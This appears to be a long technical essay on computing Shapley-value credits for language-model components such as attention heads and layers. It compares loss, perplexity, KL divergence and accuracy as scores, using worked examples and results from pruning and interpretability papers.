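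Damaged models can perform worse than chance. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss) of LLaMA models after deleting the 70% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. Perplexity was 48,426 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 84,531 for the 13-billion-parameter one, while a uniform guess over LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. When a more careful pruning method removed the same share of weights from the smaller model, its perplexity was 18.42. How badly a model fails therefore depends heavily on how its parts are removed, as well as on how much is left.

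Removing even one head can raise the loss by several nats. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads in a small transformer, one at a time. Early in training, zeroing a head never raised the loss by as much as 0.02 nats. After the model had learned its task, zeroing any head in the first layer raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The paper warns that zeroing gives later layers inputs unlike those they had in training, so these figures may include damage from the unfamiliar inputs as well as the effect of losing the head's function. In a Shapley calculation, most coalitions combine many such removals. A researcher who uses loss should therefore report the empty coalition's score and the loss of a uniform guess alongside the credits.

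### A few tokens can supply most of the credit

Researchers usually average the loss over thousands of tokens of ordinary text. Shapley values are linear, so a component's credit for the mean loss is the mean of its credits for individual tokens. Averaging therefore adds no interactions beyond those that each token's curve creates.

Averaging the loss over tokens gives every nat the same weight, whichever token it comes from. Suppose that ablating a group of heads raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each of 99 tokens and by 12 nats on one other. That one token supplies 92% of the 12.99-nat total. If head A accounts for the change on that token and head B for the change on all the others, A's credit for the mean loss is 0.12 and B's is 0.0099. A researcher might conclude that A matters twelve times as much as B to the model's performance on this text, although B helps on 99% of the tokens.

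Linearity also reduces the computation needed to average credits over many examples. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) present SAGE, a method that credits input features for reducing a model's loss over a whole dataset. SAGE estimates each feature's average credit directly by sampling examples and feature orders together. Explaining every example separately and averaging the results took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. But SAGE doesn't produce accurate credits for single examples, which a researcher would need to notice that one token dominates.

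Measured losses vary widely across tokens. Guo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on short, simple stories. Its mean loss was 1.44 nats, its median was 0.61, and the 95th percentile was 5.57. About 47% of tokens had a loss below 0.5 nats, and together they can account for at most 9% of the total loss. The 6.5% of tokens above 5 nats account for at least 24%.

A high loss on a token does not always mean the model has failed. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on web text. This entropy equals the expected loss if the model's probabilities are right. It was above 5 in a non-negligible number of contexts, so a high loss is expected there. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found a long tail of high losses after fine-tuning a model on step-by-step solutions written by other models. For solutions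 by DeepSeek-R1, typical words in the tail were "Perhaps" and "Another", which introduce a new approach. For solutions by gpt-oss-120b, they included "Thus" and "yields".

The tail of high losses also depends on how the text is split into tokens. *SuperBPE* (2025) introduces a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words, and a model trained with it had far fewer tokens with very high losses. A component's credit for the mean loss could therefore differ between two models partly because of their tokenizers.

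In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, the tail of high losses mostly reflected formatting. They fine-tuned a model on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. Between epochs 4 and 12, mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. The highest losses came mainly from fill-in-the-blank phrasings, where the model was more likely to continue with a question mark. It could still answer questions about the same facts in other phrasings. A component that prevented the question marks would get a lot of credit under mean loss even if it stored none of the facts.

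A high loss does not by itself give a token influence over the credits. If the loss is 12 nats both with and without the components under study, the token contributes nothing. What matters is the change, for which the evidence is thinner. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studied a cluster of heads that write information about a token's position into the residual stream. Removing that information raised the loss by 0.0117 nats per token on average, compared with 0.0011 for a random removal of the same size. The effect varied with the type of token being predicted:

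| Type of token | Change in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Inside a number | +0.028 |
| Start of a word | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Continuation of a word | −0.006 |

The removal made the model slightly better at continuing words, which is not visible in the overall average. These figures are also averages, so they do not show whether a few numbers account for most of the effect on numeric tokens.

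Which tokens dominate also depends on how much of the model the researcher ablates. If ablating everything makes GPT-2 Medium guess uniformly, a token with a final loss of 0.1 nats adds 10.7 nats to the total, and one with a final loss of 8 adds 2.8. Every token then contributes a fair amount, and the easiest ones contribute the most. If the players are ten heads in an otherwise intact model, many tokens may barely change, and a handful could account for nearly all the credit.

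### Medians, clipping and subsets of tokens

The median limits the influence of extreme tokens, but it is not linear. In this example, component A lowers the loss by 3 nats on token 1, and component B lowers it by 3 nats on token 2.

| Components left intact | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean saving | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
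| B only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With the mean as the score, A and B each get a credit of 1 and their interaction is 0. With the median, each gets 1.5 and their interaction is 3, as if neither had any effect without the other, although they never act on the same token. Computing credits for each token and then taking each component's median avoids this false synergy, but it gives both components zero, and such medians do not generally sum to the change in any score.

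A change can also improve the median loss but worsen the mean, or the reverse. Guo and colleagues trained one student model to imitate only its teacher's five most likely next tokens, and another to imitate the full distribution. The first student had a lower median loss (0.525 against 0.632) but a higher mean loss (1.708 against 1.489), and a language model judge rated its stories higher. A component that improves predictions of typical tokens but worsens those of rare ones could likewise receive credits of opposite sign under the median and the mean. The median can also be misleading, as in the experiment with invented facts, where it kept falling until the last epoch, long after accuracy had peaked. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, the median and the 95th percentile together, and relying on the mean when the goal is accurate probabilities or good predictions of rare tokens.

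Clipping replaces any loss above a cap with the cap. If the researcher clips each token's loss before averaging, a component's credit is still the average of its per-token credits, but the cap adds a second bend to each token's loss curve. For example, the two components that each add 2 logits from a baseline of −8 give losses of about 8 nats with neither, 6 with one and 4 with both, so they barely interact. With a cap of 5, these losses become 5, 5 and 4, and the components appear to have a synergy of about 1 nat.

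One reason to clip the loss is statistical. When ablated components are replaced with random draws, a researcher has to estimate each coalition's loss from a sample. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* guarantees the accuracy of these estimates only for a bounded loss, and the sample size it requires is proportional to the square of the loss's range. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the estimates for all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads are within 0.1 nats. By the paper's formula, this takes about 62,000 samples per coalition if the loss can range over 10.8 nats, and about 13,000 if it can range over 5. These are worst-case figures, and the paper uses clipping only where the range of observed losses justifies it.

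In their evaluation, Kavuri and colleagues add a small constant to each probability before taking the logarithm. This prevents numerical errors but also caps the loss, which is easy to miss. A constant of $10^{-10}$, for example, caps it at about 23 nats. To choose neurons, they add up the absolute changes in log-probability over a fixed list of words. The absolute value breaks linearity, since a neuron that raises one word's log-probability by 1 nat and lowers another's by 1 nat gets the same score as a neuron that raises both by 1 nat.

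Averaging over only some tokens, such as numbers or names, preserves linearity if the researcher fixes the subset in advance. Choosing a new subset for each coalition, such as the tenth of tokens with the highest loss, breaks linearity for the same reason the median does.

### Perplexity and its inverse

Perplexity applies one more curve, after the averaging:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss over all tokens. Applying the exponential to the mean makes components interact even if they act on different tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens and a mean loss of 4 nats. A saves 2 nats on the first token, and B saves 2 nats on the second.

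| Components left intact | Mean loss | Perplexity | Inverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 54.6 | 0.018 |
| A only | 3 | 20.1 | 0.050 |
| B only | 3 | 20.1 | 0.050 |
| A and B | 2 | 7.4 | 0.135 |

Components A and B do not interact in mean loss. They look redundant in perplexity, because the first one added lowers it by 34.5 and the second by only 12.7. They look synergistic in inverse perplexity, because the first one added raises it by 0.031 and the second by 0.086.

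The two scales also place most of the credit at opposite ends of the range. Sun and colleagues report perplexities of 48,426, 70.84 and 18.42 for LLaMA-7B after three kinds of pruning, and 5.68 for the intact model. If these were the scores of successively larger coalitions, the improvement from worst to best would divide as follows.

| Change in perplexity | Share in loss | Share in perplexity | Share in inverse perplexity |
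|---|---|---|---|
| 48,426 to 70.84 | 72% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 70.84 to 18.42 | 15% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 18.42 to 5.68 | 13% | 0.03% | 69% |

Using perplexity as the score gives nearly all the credit to components that rescue the model from complete failure, while using inverse perplexity gives most of it to components that improve an already working model.

### What Sun and colleagues' layer values add up to

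Sun and colleagues use inverse perplexity to decide how heavily to prune each layer. They treat the layers as players and assume that a model with no layers scores 0. This assumption makes almost no difference on their scale, because a uniform guess over LLaMA's vocabulary would score 1/32,000, or about 0.00003, while the intact 7-billion-parameter model scores 1/5.68, or 0.176. With all coalitions included, the Shapley values would sum to about 0.176 under either baseline. The assumption would be impossible on the loss scale, where an inverse perplexity of 0 means an infinite loss.

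LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, too many for scoring every coalition, so Sun and colleagues restrict the calculation. For each layer $t$ they take a window $W_t$ of $N$ neighbouring layers, usually centred on $t$, and keep the set $R_t$ of all layers outside it intact. With the ordinary Shapley weights for $N$ players, the value of layer $t$ is

$$\hat\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq W_t \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(R_t \cup S \cup \{t\}) - v(R_t \cup S)\right].$$

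The coefficient in Sun and colleagues' paper is the reciprocal of the Shapley weight. This is presumably a misprint, because they describe the result as an average. A window of five layers needs at most 512 runs. Sun and colleagues argue that coalitions with only a few scattered layers reveal little about how the layers work in a functioning model.

As a result, the calculation never uses the empty coalition, so assuming it scores 0 has no effect. Within a single window, the Shapley values of all $N$ layers sum to the intact model's score minus its score without the window. But Sun and colleagues keep only one layer's value from each window, so the 32 published values come from 32 different games and have no fixed total.

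Two extreme cases show how much the total can vary. If removing any single layer reduced the inverse perplexity to nearly zero, the layers in each window would share the full 0.176 equally. The 32 values would then sum to 32/3, or about 10.7, times the intact model's score with windows of three, and about 4.6 times with windows of seven. If removing some or all of the layers in any one window left the score unchanged, every value would be zero. The values would sum to the difference in score between the full and empty models only if layers contributed additively to inverse perplexity.

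The total of the values does not matter for pruning, because Sun and colleagues rescale them using the smallest and largest values before setting each layer's share of pruned weights. Multiplying them all by a constant therefore changes nothing. The approach works well in many of their tests. When they removed 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights with the standard method Wanda, uneven pruning based on these values reduced perplexity from 70.84 to 34.95. At 50%, perplexity fell only from 7.09 to 7.06, and a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, became slightly worse. These results support using the values to decide which layers to prune less, but not treating them as shares of the model's performance.

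### Averaging before or after taking the loss

As with log-odds, the order of averaging and applying the metric matters for loss. With random substitutes, one can average the losses of a coalition's outputs or take the loss of their average probability. Suppose half the substitutes give the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.01. The expected loss is 2.36 nats, while the loss of the average probability, 0.455, is 0.79 nats. Because the loss curve is convex, the expected loss is always at least as large as the loss of the average probability.

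The full coalition has no substitutes, so both procedures give it the same score. If the full model's probability is 0.9 and the empty coalition has the outputs above, the credits sum to 2.25 nats with expected loss and 0.68 nats with the loss of the averaged prediction. For squared error, a coalition's two scores differ by the variance of its predictions across substitutes.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calculates Shapley values of a tree model's loss against one background example at a time, then averages them. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) also averages after taking the loss, using squared error. SAGE averages the predictions first and scores each coalition by the loss of that average. According to the 2019 paper, there is no simple, exact way to adjust the Shapley values of a model's output for a nonlinear transformation such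 as a loss. A researcher who already has credits in logits must therefore rescore the coalitions to get credits in loss.

Shapley values of a single example's loss are usually called LossSHAP, but the name does not specify whether to average the predictions before taking the loss or take the loss of each prediction and then average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares 26 explanation methods, writes LossSHAP as the loss of an averaged prediction. SAGE values are the average of LossSHAP values over a dataset in that form, but not when LossSHAP uses the expected loss.

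Covert and colleagues give two arguments for averaging predictions before computing the loss. First, averaging over the missing features given the known ones produces a prediction that is closer, on average, to the full model's prediction than any other based only on the known features. Second, if the model is optimal, a coalition's score equals the mutual information between its features and the answer, in nats. The credits are then never negative, and they sum to the mutual information between all the features and the answer. This interpretation does not carry over to ablated components. A transformer with half its heads replaced by averages is not the best possible predictor given what the other heads compute, so its loss reflects both missing information and malfunction caused by the ablation.

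Expected loss has a more practical meaning because it is the average loss of the ablated models a researcher ran. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* therefore uses it to measure what a deployed model relies on. Expected loss is also more sensitive to rare, disastrous substitutes, such as those in the example above that leave a probability of 0.01.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) compares SAGE with an approach that starts from the model's average loss over the dataset. The correct answer then becomes a player alongside the input features, and the credits explain why the model does better or worse than usual on one example. According to the paper, neither approach is better. For a token with a loss of 5 nats in a text with a mean of 3.25, these credits would account for the extra 1.75 nats rather than the improvement over a fully ablated model.

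### Divergence from the full model

A researcher can also score a coalition by how closely its predictions match those of the full model, without using a correct answer. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the full model's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ is the coalition's. This is the coalition's average loss on tokens drawn from the full model's predictions, minus a constant. It measures fidelity rather than performance, so removing a component that makes the full model worse still counts as a departure.

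The divergence is zero for the full model and can never be negative, so it starts out flat. Suppose that removing component $i$ changes the logits by the vector $\delta_i$, whichever other components are present. For small changes,

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta_i),$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability in the full model. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. Removing two components together gives

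$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta_j) + \operatorname{Cov}_p(\delta_i, \delta_j).$$

The covariance is an interaction between components that are additive in the logits. For example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2 between two possible tokens, and two components each contribute 0.2 to that difference. Removing either one produces a divergence of 0.0022 nats, while removing both produces 0.0093, more than four times as much. The components look redundant because removing both produces more divergence than the two separate removals combined.

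If the components push in opposite directions, removing both can do less harm than removing one, and a component can get negative credit even if removing it alone does harm. In this quadratic approximation, component $i$ receives $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Cov}_p(\delta_i, \sum_j \delta_j)$, half the covariance between its own effect and the combined effect of all the players. Suppose one component adds 0.6 logits and another subtracts 0.2, again with a full logit difference of 2. Their credits are about +0.0126 and −0.0042 nats, although removing the second component alone moves the predictions away from the full model's by about 0.002 nats.

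## Accuracy as the score

Probability and loss bend gradually, while accuracy on a single prompt jumps from 0 to 1 as the logit difference crosses zero. (As before, we assume that the correct token and the foil are the only candidates.)

### Components as voters

Suppose the fully ablated model has a baseline logit difference of $b = -3.5$ and every component adds a fixed positive amount. A coalition then answers correctly if its contributions add up to more than $-b = 3.5$. Game theorists call this a weighted voting game. The components are like parties in a parliament, their contributions are like seats, and $-b$ is the quota, which a coalition must exceed to pass a bill.

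As the components join one at a time, the running total crosses the quota exactly once. The component that makes it cross has a marginal contribution of 1, and all the others have 0. A component's Shapley value is the share of orders in which adding it changes the answer from wrong to right. The values sum to 1 whenever the full model answers correctly and the ablated one does not. Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed this measure of voting power, now called the Shapley–Shubik index, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), which applies it to the US Congress, among other cases.

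A party's voting power can differ greatly from its share of seats. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 50, 50 and 20 seats. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so all three are equally powerful. Similarly, when accuracy is the score, three components that add 5, 5 and 2 logits to a baseline of −6 receive equal credit of 1/3 each.

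The analogy holds only if contributions are positive. A component that lowers the logit difference can only change the answer from right to wrong, so its credit is the negative of the fraction of orders in which it does so.

### Sweeping the baseline

Components X, Y and Z from the earlier example add 3, 2 and 1 logits. The next table shows their credits on six prompts that differ only in the baseline.

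| Baseline | What a correct answer requires | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | any component | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1.5 | X or Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −2.5 | X, or both Y and Z | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| −3.5 | X, and either Y or Z | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| −4.5 | X and Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −5.5 | all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Z adds one logit in every row, but its credit ranges from 0 to 1/3. Its credit is 0 at a baseline of −1.5 because Z cannot correct the answer alone, and the answer is already right once X or Y is present. A researcher who tested only this prompt would conclude that Z does nothing.

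The rows for −2.5 and −3.5 have the same credits, although X's role is different. From −2.5, X is sufficient by itself, but Y and Z together can replace it. From −3.5, X is necessary but not sufficient. The credits match because a component that tips the answer in one order from −2.5 also tips it in the reverse order from −3.5. The same symmetry pairs −1.5 with −4.5 and −0.5 with −5.5.

Small changes in the baseline can have a large effect on Shapley values. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) notes that very small changes to the quota can make the values fluctuate sharply. *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, by Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, starts from an earlier finding that changing the quota can significantly alter a player's power.

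The baseline also affects how concentrated the credit looks. Suppose one head adds 4 logits and 60 others add 0.1 each, so the large head supplies 40% of the total. With a baseline of −5.05, the large head makes the answer correct if between 11 and 50 of the small heads have been added before it. That is true in 40 of its 61 possible positions, so its credit is 66%. With a baseline of −1.05, it makes the answer correct only if at most 10 small heads have been added before it, so its credit is 18%.

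### Why the average comes out exactly right

The average credits in the last row of the table, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, are proportional to the logits. To see why, take any order, such as Y, X, Z. Adding Y moves the running total from 0 to 2, adding X moves it from 2 to 5, and adding Z moves it from 5 to 6. The six quotas are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5. Two of them fall in Y's range, three in X's and one in Z's.

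Changing the order moves the stretches but keeps their lengths the same, so in every order X tips three of the six answers, Y tips two and Z tips one.

The six rows can also be treated as a test set of six prompts. Each logit in a coalition gets one more prompt right, so X alone scores 3/6, and X and Y together score 5/6. Accuracy over the whole set is linear in the total logits, so the components do not interact under this score. Their interactions on individual prompts cancel in the average.

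For a larger test set, let $F(t)$ be the share of prompts whose quota is below $t$. If each component contributes the same amount on every prompt, the accuracy of a coalition is

$$v(S) = F\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big).$$

The distribution of the prompts' baselines therefore determines the shape of the metric. If the quotas are spread evenly between 0 and the components' total contribution, $F$ is linear over that range, and each component's credit is proportional to the logits it contributes. Similarly, in voting, a player's expected power is proportional to its weight when the quota is random, a result that Zick's *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games* describes as already known.

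If the baselines are distributed differently, accuracy behaves like a different metric. For example, if they follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) centred on −3.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.8, accuracy has the same curve as the probability of the correct token on one prompt with a baseline of −3.5. X, Y and Z then get the same credits as they did for probability earlier.

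Some prompts add no credit because the model gets them right even when fully ablated or wrong even when intact. Suppose only 30% of prompts have baselines between −6 and 0, spread evenly over that range. The credits then sum to 0.3, with 0.15 for X, 0.10 for Y and 0.05 for Z.

When accuracy is the score, the efficiency sum is the share of prompts whose answers the components change from wrong to right, minus the share they change from right to wrong. A sum of 0.2 could mean that 20% of answers become right and none become wrong, or that 35% become right and 15% become wrong.

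Real components contribute different amounts on different prompts, so a component's credit is proportional to its average contribution only if the baselines are spread as evenly on prompts where it contributes a lot as on prompts where it contributes a little. A component that acts mainly on borderline prompts gets more than a proportional share of the credit.

### When margins cluster

A test set's baselines may not be evenly spread. Suppose half of the prompts have a baseline of −1.5 and the other half −4.5. The average baseline is still −3, as it was for the six prompts above, but X and Y now receive 1/2 each and Z receives 0. Sampling more prompts from the same distribution would leave Z's credit at zero, even though Z adds a logit on every prompt.

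Clustering can also magnify trivial differences. Consider three components that add 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 logits:

| Baseline | Credit for 1.1 | Credit for 1.0 | Credit for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −0.95 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a baseline of −0.95, each of the two larger components can correct the answer alone, but the smallest cannot. If most prompts had baselines near this value, a component with half the credit and one with none would differ by a tenth of a logit.

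Oren and colleagues study this effect in elections where voters choose among the parties at random, so all parties win nearly the same number of seats. If the quota is well away from every multiple of the average party size, all parties are very likely to have equal power. If it is close to a small multiple, the weakest party's expected power is only about half of an equal share. When the quota is near half of all seats, the disparity mostly disappears, because the coalitions close to winning contain many parties and small differences matter less.

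These swings affect only some quotas. Zick shows that for certain distributions of weights, power is roughly proportional to weight at many quotas as well as on average. A test set with a wide range of difficulty should therefore be fairly safe from these swings. Margins are more likely to cluster in a test set built from a single template, where every prompt is about equally hard.

### The chance floor

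A model with most of its components ablated may be unable to do a task, yet its accuracy rarely falls to zero. On multiple-choice tests, researchers usually count an answer as correct if the model ranks the right option above the others. Guessing then gives an accuracy of about 1/2 with two options and 1/4 with four. If the model has to produce the answer from its whole vocabulary, guessing is almost never correct.

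The credits sum to roughly the model's accuracy above chance. If a model scores 80%, they total about 30 percentage points on a two-way test, where chance is 50%, and about 55 on a four-way test, where chance is 25%.

Accuracy can stay at the floor while individual answers keep changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so a component with a marginal contribution of zero may still be affecting the model.

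Accuracy can also change sharply after a network has stopped working. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from SqueezeNet, a network that classified faces by gender, and tested it on images of which 60% belonged to one class. Accuracy dropped sharply from 60% to 40%, which they attribute to the class imbalance. Presumably the broken network gave every face one label, and then gave every face the other. The filter whose removal caused the switch would have a marginal contribution of 20 points, although the network could not recognise gender before or after the removal.

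### Studies of attention heads

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to use accuracy to compute Shapley values for the parts of large networks. For Inception-v3, they scored each coalition of filters by its overall accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. Two later studies applied their method to attention heads.

Held and Yang used accuracy on 512 examples in each language. They studied part-of-speech tagging as well as the test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the heads with negative values improved tagging in six of thirteen languages. Chinese improved most, from 50.2% to 62.6%, after they removed 18 of the 144 heads. In the other seven languages no head had a clearly negative value, so they removed none.

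*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) also uses accuracy as the score. Fekete and Bjerva trained BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models with 144 heads each, to identify which of two sentences is grammatical. They computed the heads' Shapley values separately for each of 67 grammatical constructions and grouped constructions with similar values. Six of the ten groups largely matched between the two models, and many contained constructions that linguists already classify together.

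The groups were tested by removing the ten heads with the highest Shapley values for one construction and measuring accuracy on the other constructions. In three of six BERT groups, this reduced accuracy significantly more on constructions inside the group than on those outside it. In at least some cases, therefore, these heads seem to do something specific to related constructions.

Both studies divide a small number of correct answers among many heads. Held and Yang's model gets 84.1% of the English inference test right. If the model without heads scores a third, the heads are responsible for about 260 of the 512 examples, or fewer than two per head. Fekete and Bjerva used 100 sentence pairs per construction, so even a perfect classifier beats chance by only 50 pairs, or about a third of a pair per head. A head that usefully increases the margin on many examples but seldom changes an answer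 would be hard to distinguish from one that does nothing.

The baseline sweep suggests that two constructions could rely on the same heads, with the same contributions in logits, and still produce different patterns of credit because one is harder. Fekete and Bjerva rescaled the credits before grouping, but this does not remove the effect, so their groups could partly reflect difficulty. If difficulty varies within each linguistic category, that would make the groups' agreement with those categories more impressive.

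### How truncated sampling works

These calculations require a lot of computation. Held and Yang needed about a hundred times as much as a gradient-based method, and several days on one GPU. To save time, researchers often skip the small coalitions, reasoning that their accuracy is at chance.

Ghorbani and Zou's procedure starts with the full network and removes filters one at a time in random order. The drop in accuracy at each step is the removed filter's marginal contribution. When accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop and record zero for every remaining filter. For SqueezeNet the threshold was 60%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. For Inception-v3 their appendices give both 10% and 20%.

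Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks it. The procedure can therefore skip more than 90% of the steps in each order, which makes it roughly ten times faster.

Held and Yang instead stop when fewer than half of the heads remain, whatever the accuracy, and Fekete and Bjerva use the same rule. Held and Yang chose it partly to avoid setting a threshold for each dataset. They also wanted the values to reflect what a head does when most of the network is present.

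KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values by regression, instead concentrates its samples on very small and very large coalitions, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues explain. If the score were accuracy, many of the very small coalitions would score at chance.

Truncation breaks the efficiency sum, because the marginal contributions in an order no longer reach the empty coalition. If skipped contributions count as zero, the credits sum to

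$$v(N) - \bar v_{\text{stop}},$$

where $\bar v_{\text{stop}}$ is the average accuracy at which sampling stops. For Inception-v3, which starts at 74%, a threshold of 20% leaves the sum somewhere between 54 and 74 points. The error is limited because the procedure stops only when little accuracy is left to lose.

Stopping at half of the heads gives no such guarantee. Leaving skipped contributions out of the average, instead of counting them as zero, doubles every credit, because each head's average then covers only the half of the orders in which it was sampled. The table shows the resulting sums for a model that scores 84% intact and 33% with no heads, which makes the true sum 51 points.

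| Average accuracy with half the heads | Sum if skipped steps count as zero | Sum if skipped steps are left out |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 51 | 102 |
| 58.5% | 25.5 | 51 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 |

Held and Yang's description fits either procedure. The choice does not affect their pruning results, because doubling a credit does not change its sign.

Some evidence suggests that truncation helps with pruning. Held and Yang removed heads in order from lowest value to highest, using either truncated values or values from plain random sampling. Accuracy was 1.6 points higher on average with the truncated values, and 15.1 points higher when 44% of the model's capacity remained. But the truncated version also used a more efficient sampling scheme, so part of its advantage may come from less noise.

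### Does the ordering survive?

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, truncate much more severely, removing at most four neighbouring layers at once. Their players are the attention and feed-forward layers of two Llama 3 models and of Mixtral 8x7B, which splits each feed-forward layer into eight "experts" and activates only some of them at a time. They define the score as "model performance" on six question-answering tests and plot accuracy in the accompanying ablations.

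They acknowledge that leaving out near-zero contributions makes the Shapley values too large, but state that the ordering remains accurate. Whether this follows depends on what the skipped coalitions contain.

A component's Shapley value is the average of $n$ numbers, its mean marginal contributions to coalitions of each size from 0 to $n-1$. If a calculation skips some sizes, and the mean contributions at those sizes are zero for every component, leaving them out multiplies every value by the same factor, so the components' ranking and shares of the total credit don't change.

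The ranking also stays the same on a single prompt with additive components, even if the skipped contributions are large. A component that adds more logits then has at least as large a mean marginal contribution as one that adds fewer, at every coalition size, so any selection of sizes gives the same ranking, apart from ties.

Neither condition clearly holds for the layers Zhang and colleagues studied. Llama 3 8B has 64 layers by their count, and removing an ordinary one lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points on average. If the losses roughly added, removing five would lower accuracy by 8 points and leave the model well above chance. The skipped coalitions therefore include many in which layers still affect accuracy.

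The order can change when one layer can back up another. Suppose layers D and E can each do the same job, worth 60 points of accuracy, and layer C independently adds 10 points.

| Layer | Shapley value | Average over coalitions missing at most four of 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| D | 30 | 1.4 |
| E | 30 | 1.4 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

D matters only when E is absent, which rarely happens if at most four layers are missing. In the second column, coalitions missing one, two, three or four layers have equal weight, and the missing layers can be anywhere in the model. If only neighbouring layers can be missing together and D and E are far apart, both get zero credit.

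Zhang and colleagues sample only neighbouring layers because, they argue, distant layers interact weakly. Yet they also hypothesise that the less important layers work together and may overlap in function, in which case truncation would hide their value. They list possible bias from the sampling method as a limitation.

Ghorbani and Zou tested their approximation on SqueezeNet, where the filter values from their faster algorithm had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary random sampling. This supports stopping at a low accuracy in that network, but it does not show that stopping after four layers would preserve the ranking in a language model.

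### Layers that everything depends on

In voting theory, a veto player belongs to every winning coalition. With a baseline of −3.5, X is a veto player because no coalition without it answers correctly. With a baseline of −5.5, all three components are veto players.

Zhang and colleagues found that some layers come close to having a veto. Removing any one of these "cornerstone layers" usually reduced the Llama models to random guessing. Nearly all of them are at the very start of the model. In Llama 3 8B, they are the first attention layer and the first two feed-forward layers.

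| Model | Share of total credit, top three layers | Average drop, one cornerstone layer removed | Average drop, one other layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

If the drops are read as percentage points of accuracy, they add up to about 185 points across all 64 layers of Llama 3 8B. But removing a single cornerstone layer takes the model most of the way to chance, so there are only about 30 points to divide. Ablating layers one at a time counts the same accuracy several times, and averaging over coalitions missing at most four layers has a similar problem. The shares in the table are therefore shares of the total of the estimated values, not of the model's accuracy above chance.

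The credit a veto component should get depends on the rest of the model. If accuracy stays at chance without it, its marginal contribution is all the accuracy above chance that the model reaches when it joins the components already present. It therefore gets credit for their effects as well as its own. The following shares assume many other components, each with a small effect.

| How the other components contribute | Share for a single veto component | Combined share for three veto components |
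|---|---|---|
| A few of them are enough for full accuracy | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Each adds the same amount | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy is at chance until 90% are present, then rises steadily | 5% | 14% |

The second row is the easiest to check. A veto component joins, on average, when half of the others are present, so it gets half of the total. With three veto components, the last to join gets the gain, and it joins on average after three quarters of the others. Each of the three is equally likely to be last, so each gets a quarter of the total.

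In the third row, the model is so fragile that most components are nearly indispensable, and the veto components no longer stand out. Zhang and colleagues' figures of 29% to 37% come entirely from coalitions close to the full model, so we cannot tell from them which row describes Llama 3. A complete calculation could give the cornerstone layers a much larger or much smaller share.

The Mixtral results show that a layer's share of credit is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it. Mixtral's top three layers have the largest share of credit among the three models, but removing a cornerstone layer damages Mixtral the least. In five of the six tests, it stayed above random guessing after losing a cornerstone layer.

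A layer can have veto power without containing the knowledge needed to answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cornerstone layers process the initial embeddings into a form that all later layers rely on. Removing a cornerstone layer would then disable the later layers, whatever knowledge they contain. As with other ablations, accuracy may also fall because the remaining layers receive unfamiliar inputs.

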